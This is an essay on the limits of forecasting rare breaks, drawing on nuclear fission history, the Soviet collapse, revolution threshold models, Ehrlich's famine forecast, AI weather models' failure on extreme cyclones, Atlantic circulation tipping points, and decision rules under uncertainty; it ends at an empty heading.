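On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short item in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported two days later that he had called the hope of releasing the atom's energy "moonshine".

Rutherford had a good model of the experiments of the day, in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Very few protons caused a reaction, because nuclei are tiny and their positive charge repels protons. If one proton in a million caused a reaction that released twenty times the energy the proton carried, the beam would return 20 units of energy for every million it used. This is a sound argument against getting power from proton beams. But newspapers reported that Rutherford dismissed anyone who looked for any way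 to get power from transforming atoms, which his argument did not justify. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic power more seriously than the reported remark suggests.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was in London when he read about the speech. In *England 1933*, a draft of his memoirs, he wrote that he was walking the streets that autumn, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to the day after the speech, although historians dispute the timing.

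Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard thought some element might absorb one neutron and give off two. Those two could cause two more reactions, which would release four neutrons, and the next round would release eight. After 80 doublings, a single neutron would have led to about as many reactions as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The inefficiency of beams would no longer matter, because the reaction would continue without one.

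Szilard had a mechanism with one part missing, an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, but he had no record of successful forecasts and no past cases to count. Nothing that physicists knew in 1933 ruled out such an element or showed that one existed. He could say what the element would have to do, but he could not name the discovery that would supply it, which is what Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge would lead us to expect. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later arranged for the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

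He then spent years on the wrong elements, first beryllium and later indium. By 21 December 1938 the idea's strongest supporter had almost given up on it, and he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any reason to maintain the patent. A few days earlier, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found that neutrons turned uranium into barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon realised that the uranium nucleus had split, and Szilard withdrew his letter in January. The American Nuclear Society notes that his concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. That is true of the reactor, but not of his earlier search for a suitable element.

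Even after the discovery of fission, good physicists disagreed. Szilard recalled that when he sent word to Enrico Fermi that a chain reaction might be possible, Fermi replied "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said that there was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. The disagreement became much clearer once Fermi gave a number, which is what Alexander wanted Cowen to do for his "distant possibility". By the spring of 1939, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons.

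In 1933, refusing to predict would have been more reasonable than dismissing nuclear power, because the failure of proton beams was no evidence about other methods. But someone who thought that nothing could be said would have had no reason to look for the missing element. Szilard only had to think success likely enough to justify a cheap search. He did not need to know that it would come in 1942, and he could not have worked that out. Anderson, in *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction*, asked his audiences how atomic energy would have developed without the war. To get the date right, a forecaster in 1933 would have had to predict the war as well as the physics.

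### Three forecasts of the Soviet collapse

Specialists on the Soviet Union had much more evidence than Szilard, including seventy years of history, but most of them did not predict its collapse. Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, ask why scholars and other experts, such as intelligence agencies, failed to foresee it. Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, quotes Achim Siegel's judgement that even in 1988 and early 1989 only a few theorists, and not the most influential ones, could imagine where events in Eastern Europe might lead.

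Most observers expected the Soviet Union to survive despite its economic troubles. These were well known, but poor and badly run states often last a long time. Many scholars also thought that a communist state was more stable than an ordinary dictatorship because it controlled jobs, news and the police. The Soviet Union had already survived a civil war, a German invasion and the death of Stalin, which seemed to support this view.

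Three writers are well known for disagreeing. Andrei Amalrik was a Soviet dissident whose essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?* appeared in English in 1970. Emmanuel Todd, a French historian and demographer, published *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall") in 1976, when he was 25. The American sociologist Randall Collins developed a theory of how states gain and lose territory. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) reports that Collins presented his forecast in 1980 to American audiences, who were then more inclined to expect defeat in the Cold War than victory. The forecast appeared in a book in 1986.

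| | Amalrik | Todd | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected date | Around 1984 | Within 10, 20 or 30 years of 1976 | Within 30 to 50 years |
| Main reason | A regime too rigid to reform would fight a war with China and lose control | Rising infant mortality and other figures showed a society in decay | The state had enemies on too many sides and a border too long to defend |
| What he got right | The republics broke away along national lines and Germany reunited | The collapse came after 15 years | The state lost Eastern Europe and then its own outer republics |
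| What he got wrong | There was no war with China, and the state lasted until 1991 | Part of the rise in infant mortality may not have been real | The collapse came decades early, without a military defeat at the border |

The date, 1984, was the most precise part of Amalrik's forecast and did him the most harm. Natan Sharansky, a dissident who was in prison that year, recalled KGB officers laughing that Amalrik was dead while they were still there. The Soviet Union collapsed seven years later. Someone who scored the forecast in 1985 would have called it a failure, although Amalrik had described the eventual break-up better than most experts.

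Todd noticed that the official Soviet infant mortality rate rose from 22.9 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, and that the government then stopped publishing the figure. Demographers later traced part of the rise to better recording of deaths in Central Asia, so some of his evidence was weaker than it looked. His conclusion may still have been reasonable, because governments rarely withhold favorable statistics.

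Hall, in *On collapse of USSR*, credits Collins with predicting the collapse. He also recalls Collins's view that the rival world-systems theory, which treats the world economy as a single system of rich and poor regions, should have led to the same prediction, but that too many of its followers sympathised with the left to see this. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, a message to the same sociologists' mailing list, agrees that Collins predicted the collapse but suspects that he may have been lucky, and is not convinced that overextension explains it.

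The suspicion applies to all three forecasters of the Soviet collapse, because each gave a different cause. If they had agreed on a mechanism and the state had then fallen that way, the case for that mechanism would be strong. Their success mainly shows that an informed person could take collapse seriously by 1980. Szilard's forecast is better evidence for his reasoning, because the reactor worked by the mechanism he had described.

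A Western government that refused to predict the Soviet Union's future in 1985 would in practice have planned for continued rivalry, because existing budgets and treaties already assumed it. But assigning even a 5% probability to a break-up might have justified a small study of who would control the Soviet nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, those weapons were in four countries.

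### Ten people and a protest

The economist Timur Kuran explained why revolutions surprise people in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), published shortly before the Berlin Wall fell. In his account, people who dislike their government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Pretending causes psychological strain, especially for people who dislike the government more. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes more rewarding, and at some point each person switches sides.

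Sociologists call that point a threshold. Granovetter (1978) had used the idea to explain riots, in which each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. In a small example, ten people will join a protest once the share of the group already protesting reaches

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent.

The first person protests alone. Nobody else will join when only 10 per cent are protesting, so the protest stops there. Suppose the second person then has a bad day at a government office, and her threshold falls from 20 per cent to 10. She joins, which raises the share to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which raises it to 30 per cent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. The tenth does not join, because that person's threshold is 100 per cent.

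Her change of mind lowers the group's average threshold from 47 to 46. If instead everyone with a threshold above 20 had come down to 20, the average would have fallen much further, to 18, but still only one person would have protested. A country full of angry people can therefore stay quiet while a more contented one has a revolution.

This theory shows that a break is possible, since a change too small for anyone to notice could cause one. It also shows why nobody can predict the date. An observer would need to know some of the thresholds almost exactly, and people have good reason to hide them. Before the second person's bad day, an observer sees only one protester in ten, the same as in a country where the other nine are happy. Opinion polls help only if people tell pollsters the truth. The Czechoslovak government did poll its citizens, but it warned researchers not to show the results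 even to their friends, according to a note in *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the revolutions of 1989.

A forecast without a date can still be useful. Suppose an observer knew all ten thresholds and knew that the second person's threshold had a 3 per cent chance of falling to 10 each year. He could say that a mass protest had a 60 per cent chance of starting within 30 years (1 − 0.97³⁰), even though the chance in any single year was no more than 3 per cent. Todd's "10, 20 or 30 years" was a forecast of this kind. But Kuran's theory does not provide this yearly probability, and neither Todd nor anyone else had a reliable way to estimate it.

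Some of the unpredictability comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people who sometimes join too early or hold back too long. In one version, someone with a threshold of 20 per cent who sees 10 per cent protesting has about a 12 per cent chance of joining at each step. In the group of ten, two people have that threshold, so the chance that at least one joins is about 22 per cent, and over several steps the gap that stopped the protest matters much less. A little randomness in individual behaviour removed most of the unpredictability in group behaviour, especially in larger groups. This limits Kuran's argument, but it helps only forecasters who know roughly how thresholds are distributed, and outsiders looking at a dictatorship don't know this.

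The political blogger Tom Slee raises a more basic objection in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012). He points out that we can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, because until then a nation of secret opponents looks the same as a nation of contented citizens. No internal uprising succeeded in Nazi Germany, so he asks which kind of nation it was. He also doubts that protests become safer as they grow, and notes that the Tiananmen Square protests did not. If larger crowds provoke more violence, some people's thresholds for joining rise as the protest spreads, and a cascade can stop halfway. Slee's first point weakens the theory as an explanation of why a particular government fell, but it supports the claim that nobody could have seen the fall coming.

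Kuran's best evidence is that even the people with the most at stake did not foresee the revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive it. Early in 1917 Lenin said that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the Tsar fell within weeks. The information these people lacked was not available to anyone.

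### The famines of the 1970s

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

Ehrlich's views were close to expert opinion, unlike Szilard's or Amalrik's. The monsoon had failed in India in 1965 and again in 1966, and the United States had shipped about a fifth of its wheat crop there. In 1967 the agronomist William Paddock and the former diplomat Paul Paddock had published a book called *Famine 1975!* The model behind these warnings was simple. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles it in 35 years, and farmers in poor countries were not keeping up. Ehrlich predicted a sudden rise in the death rate because he assumed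 that existing trends in farming would continue, much as Malthus had done.

Those who disagreed had reasons to expect farming to change. In 1965 the economist Ester Boserup had argued that growing populations lead farmers to adopt more intensive methods. Plant breeders had developed short wheat plants that could carry much more grain without falling over. In March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book came out, William Gaud, the head of the US foreign aid agency, described record harvests in several Asian countries and called them a "green revolution". India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Farmers were already growing the new wheat that Ehrlich left out of his forecast, whereas Szilard had to wait five years for the discovery he needed.

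World population grew from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 5.3 billion in 1990. Over roughly the same period, according to United Nations figures, the average food supply rose from about 2,360 kilocalories per person per day to about 2,650. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s. Ehrlich later defended his warning by pointing to deaths from chronic hunger and related diseases, which are much more common than famine deaths. But those deaths were already common before 1968, and the world's death rate fell instead of rising.

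The mistake could have led to deaths. The Paddocks wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries they thought it could not save, including India, and Ehrlich supported their approach. His advice depended on his being nearly certain. Neither someone who refused to predict nor someone who gave a terrible famine a 30% chance would have had grounds for abandoning anyone, and the second would have had a strong reason to send grain and fertiliser.

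### What the wager tested

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make resources cheaper, and in 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet with him on this. According to *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009), Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

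Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) notes that people have cited the bet's result for decades as evidence that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers. To test how much that result depended on the decade, Kiel and colleagues repeated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent. With 25-year periods, he would have won 59 per cent of them. They conclude that Simon was lucky, because the decade that began in 1980 was one of Ehrlich's 15 worst.

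Their 98 periods overlap, though, so they are not separate tests. The decade starting in 1980 shares nine years with the one starting in 1981, and a century contains only ten decades that do not overlap. Kiel and colleagues quote an earlier study in which Simon would have won five of those ten by large margins, and would also have won a bet over the whole century. Both findings can be true. If a price rises by 40 per cent in each of two decades and halves in the third, Ehrlich wins two decades out of three with an average gain of 10 per cent, but the price ends slightly lower than it began. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book on the wager, attributes much of Ehrlich's advantage to the collapse of commodity prices after the First World War. Such a crash leaves prices low at the start of many later periods.

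It is also hard to say what winning the bet would have shown. Kiel and colleagues point out that prices rise and fall with recessions, wars, cartels and speculation. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that a price shows only how scarce one resource is compared with others, so all resources could run down together without their prices showing it. He calls both men unskilled and Simon lucky. *Better lucky than good* analyses the bet as a short sale, a trade that pays off when a price falls. Simon could win at most $1,000, if the metals became worthless, while his possible loss had no limit. He accepted those terms and let Ehrlich choose the metals, which shows how confident he was but not whether his confidence was justified.

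In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on trends such as global temperature. Simon refused because the trends did not directly measure human well-being. *Care to Wager Again?*, by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won the first decade on the indicators that could be measured satisfactorily. Ehrlich therefore probably would have won a bet about the environment after losing one about metals, but neither bet tested his forecast of famine. That forecast failed because people did not starve in the numbers he predicted.

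### Predictions that nobody remembers

Knowing the outcome changes how we see all three cases. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution was inevitable, yet took the world by surprise. Kuran's explanation for why a surprising revolution later seems inevitable is that once people can safely complain, historians have so many grievances to choose from that almost any theory will fit some of them. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car in the Soviet Union* (Gimelstein, 2013), a summary of Kuran's work on 1989, also describes latecomers to the revolution who present themselves as long-standing opponents of the old regime.

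People can honestly misremember what they predicted. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were. Later they asked the same students to recall their answers. For events that the students believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This experiment, which *Now out of Never* cites, is a good reason to rely only on what forecasters wrote down at the time. Even written forecasts can mislead if readers remember only the striking part, as they did with Rutherford's "moonshine".

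The choice of cases is a more serious problem, since people remember Szilard and Amalrik because of what happened afterwards. Suppose that 50 writers each name a government that will fall within twenty years, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one of them is right is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Historians will study that writer's reasons and forget the other 49 writers. Lists of people who foresaw the Soviet collapse sometimes include the economist Ravi Batra, whose 1978 book *The Downfall of Capitalism and Communism* also predicted the fall of capitalism, which has not happened.

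H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, describes atomic bombs and has a scientist solve the problem of releasing atomic energy in 1933. Szilard, who had read the novel, thought of the chain reaction that same year. Wells extrapolated the bombs intelligently from what physicists knew about radioactivity, but the matching date must have been a coincidence, and nobody has counted the novels whose predictions were wrong.

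Kuran's evidence has the same weakness. He compares his work to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks, and he deliberately studies only revolutions that nobody expected. This is a sensible way to learn how surprises happen, but it cannot show how often revolutions come as a surprise. That would require also counting the revolutions that observers expected, both those that happened and those that never came. Researchers have made systematic counts of this kind for wars and jumps in technology, which leave records. A revolution that never happened leaves little evidence beyond a few confident articles predicting it.

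## Experiments and warning signs in physical systems

Unlike historians, who cannot rerun the 1980s to find out what a forecaster would have needed to know, weather researchers can choose which past weather an AI model learns from and then test it on storms stronger than any it learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with a model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

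FourCastNet predicts the weather without using equations of physics. It was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. Given the current values of 20 atmospheric variables, it predicts their values six hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one, and so on for several days.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones (Category 5 on a scale of 1 to 5) after learning only from weak ones. Because stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre, they removed every snapshot of the weather in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 or above. They also prepared three other reduced sets of data for comparison, trained five copies of the model on each set, and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

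| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About as good |
| All strong tropical storms removed, also a quarter of the data | Storms stop strengthening at about Category 3 |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Much better there than with all strong storms removed, but worse than with full data |
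| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | The same pattern |

The failure was large for Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and none of their five-day forecasts fell below 980 hectopascals. These models predicted weakening whenever a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data.

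The second row of the table rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had too little data. The models trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather and cyclone paths as well as the others did, so checking only their average accuracy would have shown nothing wrong. Thirty years of good results similarly gave no sign that the Beige Book recession model was about to fail.

### Why storms from another ocean helped

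Even the reduced data contained many very low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often reach them, but those storms did not help the models. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The models did benefit from training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms in the test, models trained without strong tropical cyclones from that region did about as well as models trained on all the data.

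This experiment is good evidence for Norton's view of induction, because "low pressure", like "wax", covers things that behave differently. But the model still needed examples of strong storms from somewhere.

A physics-based model needs fewer examples because it calculates how air moves from equations that hold for storms of any strength. In a cyclone, for instance, the inward push of pressure on each kilogram of air is close to

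*V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *V* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre and *f* reflects the Earth's rotation. Take a point 40 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20 degrees north. If the wind there rises from 40 to 80 metres a second, the push must become almost four times as strong. Nobody has to have measured such a storm to work this out. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule near the centres of storms, and they broke it about as badly when the model had learned from everything. It could forecast a strong storm without respecting the physics, provided that it had seen others like it.

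Kerry Emanuel and Ning Lin used the term *gray swan* for a storm that no one would predict from history but that can be foreseen from physical knowledge. According to *Assessing Catastrophes*, they combined such knowledge with historical data to estimate storm surges beyond any on record. Asteroid estimates also combine known physics with a count of past events. Physics-based models still have to approximate clouds and other processes too small to calculate directly, so they can also fail in new conditions. But *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that they forecast real record-breaking events better than AI models did.

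AI forecasts of cyclones have since become very good. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model whose forecasts of storms from 2023 to 2025 were, on average, as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones. Two of them, already in operational use, outperformed a leading physics-based system by more near cyclones than across the globe. Neither result contradicts the experiment, because these models had strong storms in their training data. However, Sun and his colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expect other AI models to fail in the same way, but this remains a conjecture.

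### Slower recovery

Many systems have no equations as reliable as those for wind, but an observer may still be able to tell that a system is approaching a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a small push can move it into a different state. As the system nears that threshold, it may recover more slowly from each push, like a ball in a bowl that is gradually becoming shallower. Once the side of the bowl is flat, the ball does not roll back at all.

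A simple equation describes the recovery. Measure how far the system is from its usual state at regular intervals, and suppose that

next deviation = φ × current deviation + new disturbance.

If φ is 0.5, a deviation of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, but if φ is 0.9, it shrinks only to 9, then 8.1, then 7.3. As φ approaches 1, the system hardly recovers between measurements. φ is also the correlation between successive values, so an observer can estimate it without knowing what the system is made of.

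Slow recovery also makes the system fluctuate more, because old disturbances have not faded when new ones arrive. Let σ² be the variance of the disturbances and *V* the variance of the deviations. If the disturbances are independent of one another, *V* = φ²*V* + σ², which gives

*V* = σ²/(1 − φ²).

The variance is 1.33σ² when φ = 0.5 and 5.26σ² when φ = 0.9, so the fluctuations become about twice as wide even though the disturbances are no larger.

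The warning can be hard to detect until the system is close to the threshold. In the simplest mathematical model of a tipping point, the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. When the system has covered three quarters of that distance, it recovers half as fast, so a recovery that took one step now takes two. If φ, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step, started at 0.5, it is now √0.5, or about 0.71. An estimate of φ from 50 measurements has a standard error of about 0.12 when the true value is 0.5, so an observer with a short record could easily dismiss the rise as chance.

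False alarms also occur, because the variance rises if the disturbances become larger, and φ rises if they become more persistent, for example when wet and dry spells last longer. A single large shock can also push a system over the threshold with no slowing beforehand.

### An experiment on two lakes

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tested these signs by changing the food web of a whole lake. Small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, dominated Peter Lake in Michigan. In 2008 and 2009 the researchers added 42 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish, to the 39 already there. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were also about 1,280 young ones. As the small fish hid or died, larger zooplankton took over and the amount of algae began to swing up and down.

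The researchers used nearby Paul Lake, where bass already dominated, as a control. The two lakes had the same weather, so a change in Peter Lake alone was probably due to the added fish. Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, every five minutes.

The variance of chlorophyll in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009, at times far above that in Paul Lake. From about the end of June to early August, the correlation between successive daily values was close to 1. Peter Lake's small fish, zooplankton and algae did not come to resemble Paul Lake's until about the middle of August 2010, so these warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

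That year is counted back from the end of the change. The researchers had started adding bass a year before the strong signals of summer 2009, so the experiment shows that the signs can reveal a shift already under way, which is easier than predicting one. Carpenter and colleagues describe the conditions as ideal. They changed the lake slowly, measured it often, and had a model of the lake that predicted where the signs would appear. They warn that the signs may fail if conditions change too fast or measurements are poor.

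### A date for the Atlantic

Researchers have looked for the same signs in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water of the North Atlantic less dense, so it sinks less easily. If the circulation collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder. Researchers have no comparable system to use as a control, and continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004.

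Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 in place of the missing measurements. They subtracted twice the global average warming from these temperatures, on the theory that the remainder reflects the strength of the circulation. From about 1970, the variance of the remainder and the correlation between its successive values were higher than chance would explain, and both kept rising. The researchers concluded that the circulation was probably approaching a tipping point.

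They then estimated when it would get there, also assuming that the circulation follows the simple model with the square root and that conditions move towards the threshold at a steady rate. Suppose recovery has slowed to half its original speed in 100 years. A quarter of the distance to the threshold remains, and since the first three quarters took a century, the last will take 33 years. If recovery has slowed only to 60 per cent, 36 per cent of the distance remains and will take 56 years. At 90 per cent, the remaining time is more than 400 years. A modest error in measuring recovery can therefore move the estimated date by decades or centuries.

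In their published paper, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that the collapse would occur around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. Their preprint a few months earlier had given a range of 2034 to 2128. Such ranges allow for chance variation in the data, but they are valid only if the assumptions are right.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the assumptions behind the Ditlevsens' method are wrong. They generated artificial data from a system that has no tipping point, but whose average drifted and whose disturbances became more persistent. The method gave a date for the system's collapse every time, because it assumes that a tipping point lies ahead.

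The sea temperature data were another problem. Ships took few measurements in the early decades, and the organisations that compile them fill the gaps in different ways. Part of the rise in variance in the Ditlevsens' data is an artefact of this gap-filling. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other compilations and got collapse dates from the 2000s to the 3000s. When they used other temperature patterns as substitutes for the circulation, some dates fell after the year 4700, and some runs gave no collapse date at all. They also doubted that the approach to the threshold would be steady. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration in the air, which determines the gas's warming effect, has risen steadily since 1850, but would continue to do so only under the most extreme emissions scenario.

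This is a strong case against the dates, and a narrower estimate from a different method does little to answer it. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimated 2040 to 2065 and noted that this agreed with earlier results. But agreement is reassuring only if the methods do not share weaknesses.

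### "We cannot say when"

Ben-Yami and her colleagues report that the circulation's recovery has slowed significantly even after allowing for uncertainties in the data, although estimates of how much vary widely. The same uncertainties make the predicted date range from 2050 to never. The researchers explain that slower recovery means the circulation is less stable than it was, whereas a date also depends on how the circulation will behave and what will happen to the climate.

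Researchers consider the probability of a future collapse highly uncertain, but they are not totally ignorant, because they treat slower recovery as a warning. Their position is closer to Kuran's account of revolutions, in which a collapse is possible but nobody can predict when it will happen. They have an advantage over his observers because they study water rather than people who may conceal their views.

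The newest studies disagree even about the past. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* identifies two periods of instability from traces in the shells of long-lived molluscs, and the overturning circulation did not collapse after the first. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) questions whether the currents have weakened at all. Direct measurements cannot yet settle this. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of data from the instruments installed in 2004, so the wait would last until some time between 2033 and 2071.

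A lack of warning signs would not be very reassuring either. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signs up to 250 years before a collapse in a detailed climate model, but detecting them required about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated collapses and found that the usual signs had no predictive skill 200 years ahead.

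Warning signs based on the physics of the ocean may work better. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In a simulation from *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted slowly north since 1993. A sudden jump would be alarming, but nobody knows whether the real Gulf Stream would also jump before a collapse.

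Some experts give a probability without a date. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* reports on an April 2026 study that compared climate models with observed temperature and saltiness. It concluded that the circulation would weaken by 43 to 59 per cent by 2100. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who has studied the circulation for 35 years, responded that the chance of a collapse, once put at 5 per cent, now seemed to be above 50 per cent, according to Ta Nea's *Κλιματικός συναγερμός* (2026). That figure is his judgement, not a result of the study, which projected a weakening. Laura Jackson of Britain's Met Office told Live Science that it was still unclear which projections were most likely. None of the models in the last major assessment by the UN's climate panel showed an abrupt collapse this century, although *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*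 notes that the panel had become less confident in this finding.

Better knowledge of the threshold would help, but it would not be enough to predict when the circulation will collapse. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* cites an estimate that this would happen at 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C, and points to evidence that the speed of warming also matters. Even an oceanographer who understood the currents perfectly would therefore have to predict how fast people will cut their emissions. The International Energy Agency's record of forecasting solar power shows how hard that is.

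## Choosing what to do when no probability is agreed

Nobody can reliably predict when the Atlantic circulation might collapse, but the governments of northern Europe still have to decide what to build and which crops to support. Changing nothing is also a decision, and a bad one if the circulation collapses. Knight's manufacturer is in the same position, because he could regret leaving his factory as it is as much as expanding it.

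"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) compares ways of running the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. The existing rules expire in 2026, so taking no action would roughly restore the rules from before 2007 rather than continue current practice. The bureau modelled current practice separately, though it too depends on agreements that are expiring.

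### Two plans for one factory

Suppose the manufacturer has two ways to expand. The unprotected plan gains 10 if there is no break in his market and loses 100 if there is. The protected plan, with costlier machines that can also make other goods, gains 6 or loses 20. If the probability of a break is *p*, the expected values are

unprotected: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

protected: 6(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 6 − 26*p*.

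The two plans have equal expected value when 84*p* = 4, which makes *p* about 4.8 per cent. Below that figure the unprotected plan has the higher expected value, and above it the protected plan does. If the manufacturer has an imprecise credence of 1 to 40 per cent, expected value doesn't determine which plan he should choose.

| | No break | Break | Expected value if *p* is 1% | Expected value if *p* is 40% | Greatest regret |
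|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −34 | 80 |
| Protected | 6 | −20 | 5.7 | −4.4 | 4 |

Two well-known rules don't need probabilities. Under the *worst-case rule*, he chooses the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. That is the protected plan, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. Under the *least-regret rule*, he works out how far each plan could fall short of the best plan for the same circumstances, and chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The unprotected plan could fall short by 80 and the protected plan by only 4, so he again chooses protection.

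*Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) describes a result that Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved in the early 1950s. They showed that only the best and worst outcomes of each option can matter to a completely ignorant person if, among other conditions, the person's choice does not change when someone relabels the possible futures or removes duplicates. This rules out averaging over the listed futures, because listing the same future twice can change the average.

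But the worst-case rule can be far too cautious. If the protected plan lost 99 in a break instead of 20, the manufacturer would still have to choose it, giving up 4 if there were no break to save 1 if there were. The least-regret rule avoids this mistake, but under it an option that the manufacturer rejects can change his choice between the others. Suppose he is offered the original two plans and a gamble that gains 200 without a break and loses 300 with one. The greatest regret is now 190 for the unprotected plan, 194 for the protected plan and 280 for the gamble. He rejects the gamble, but adding it has made him switch from the protected plan to the unprotected one.

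### When holding back is also dangerous

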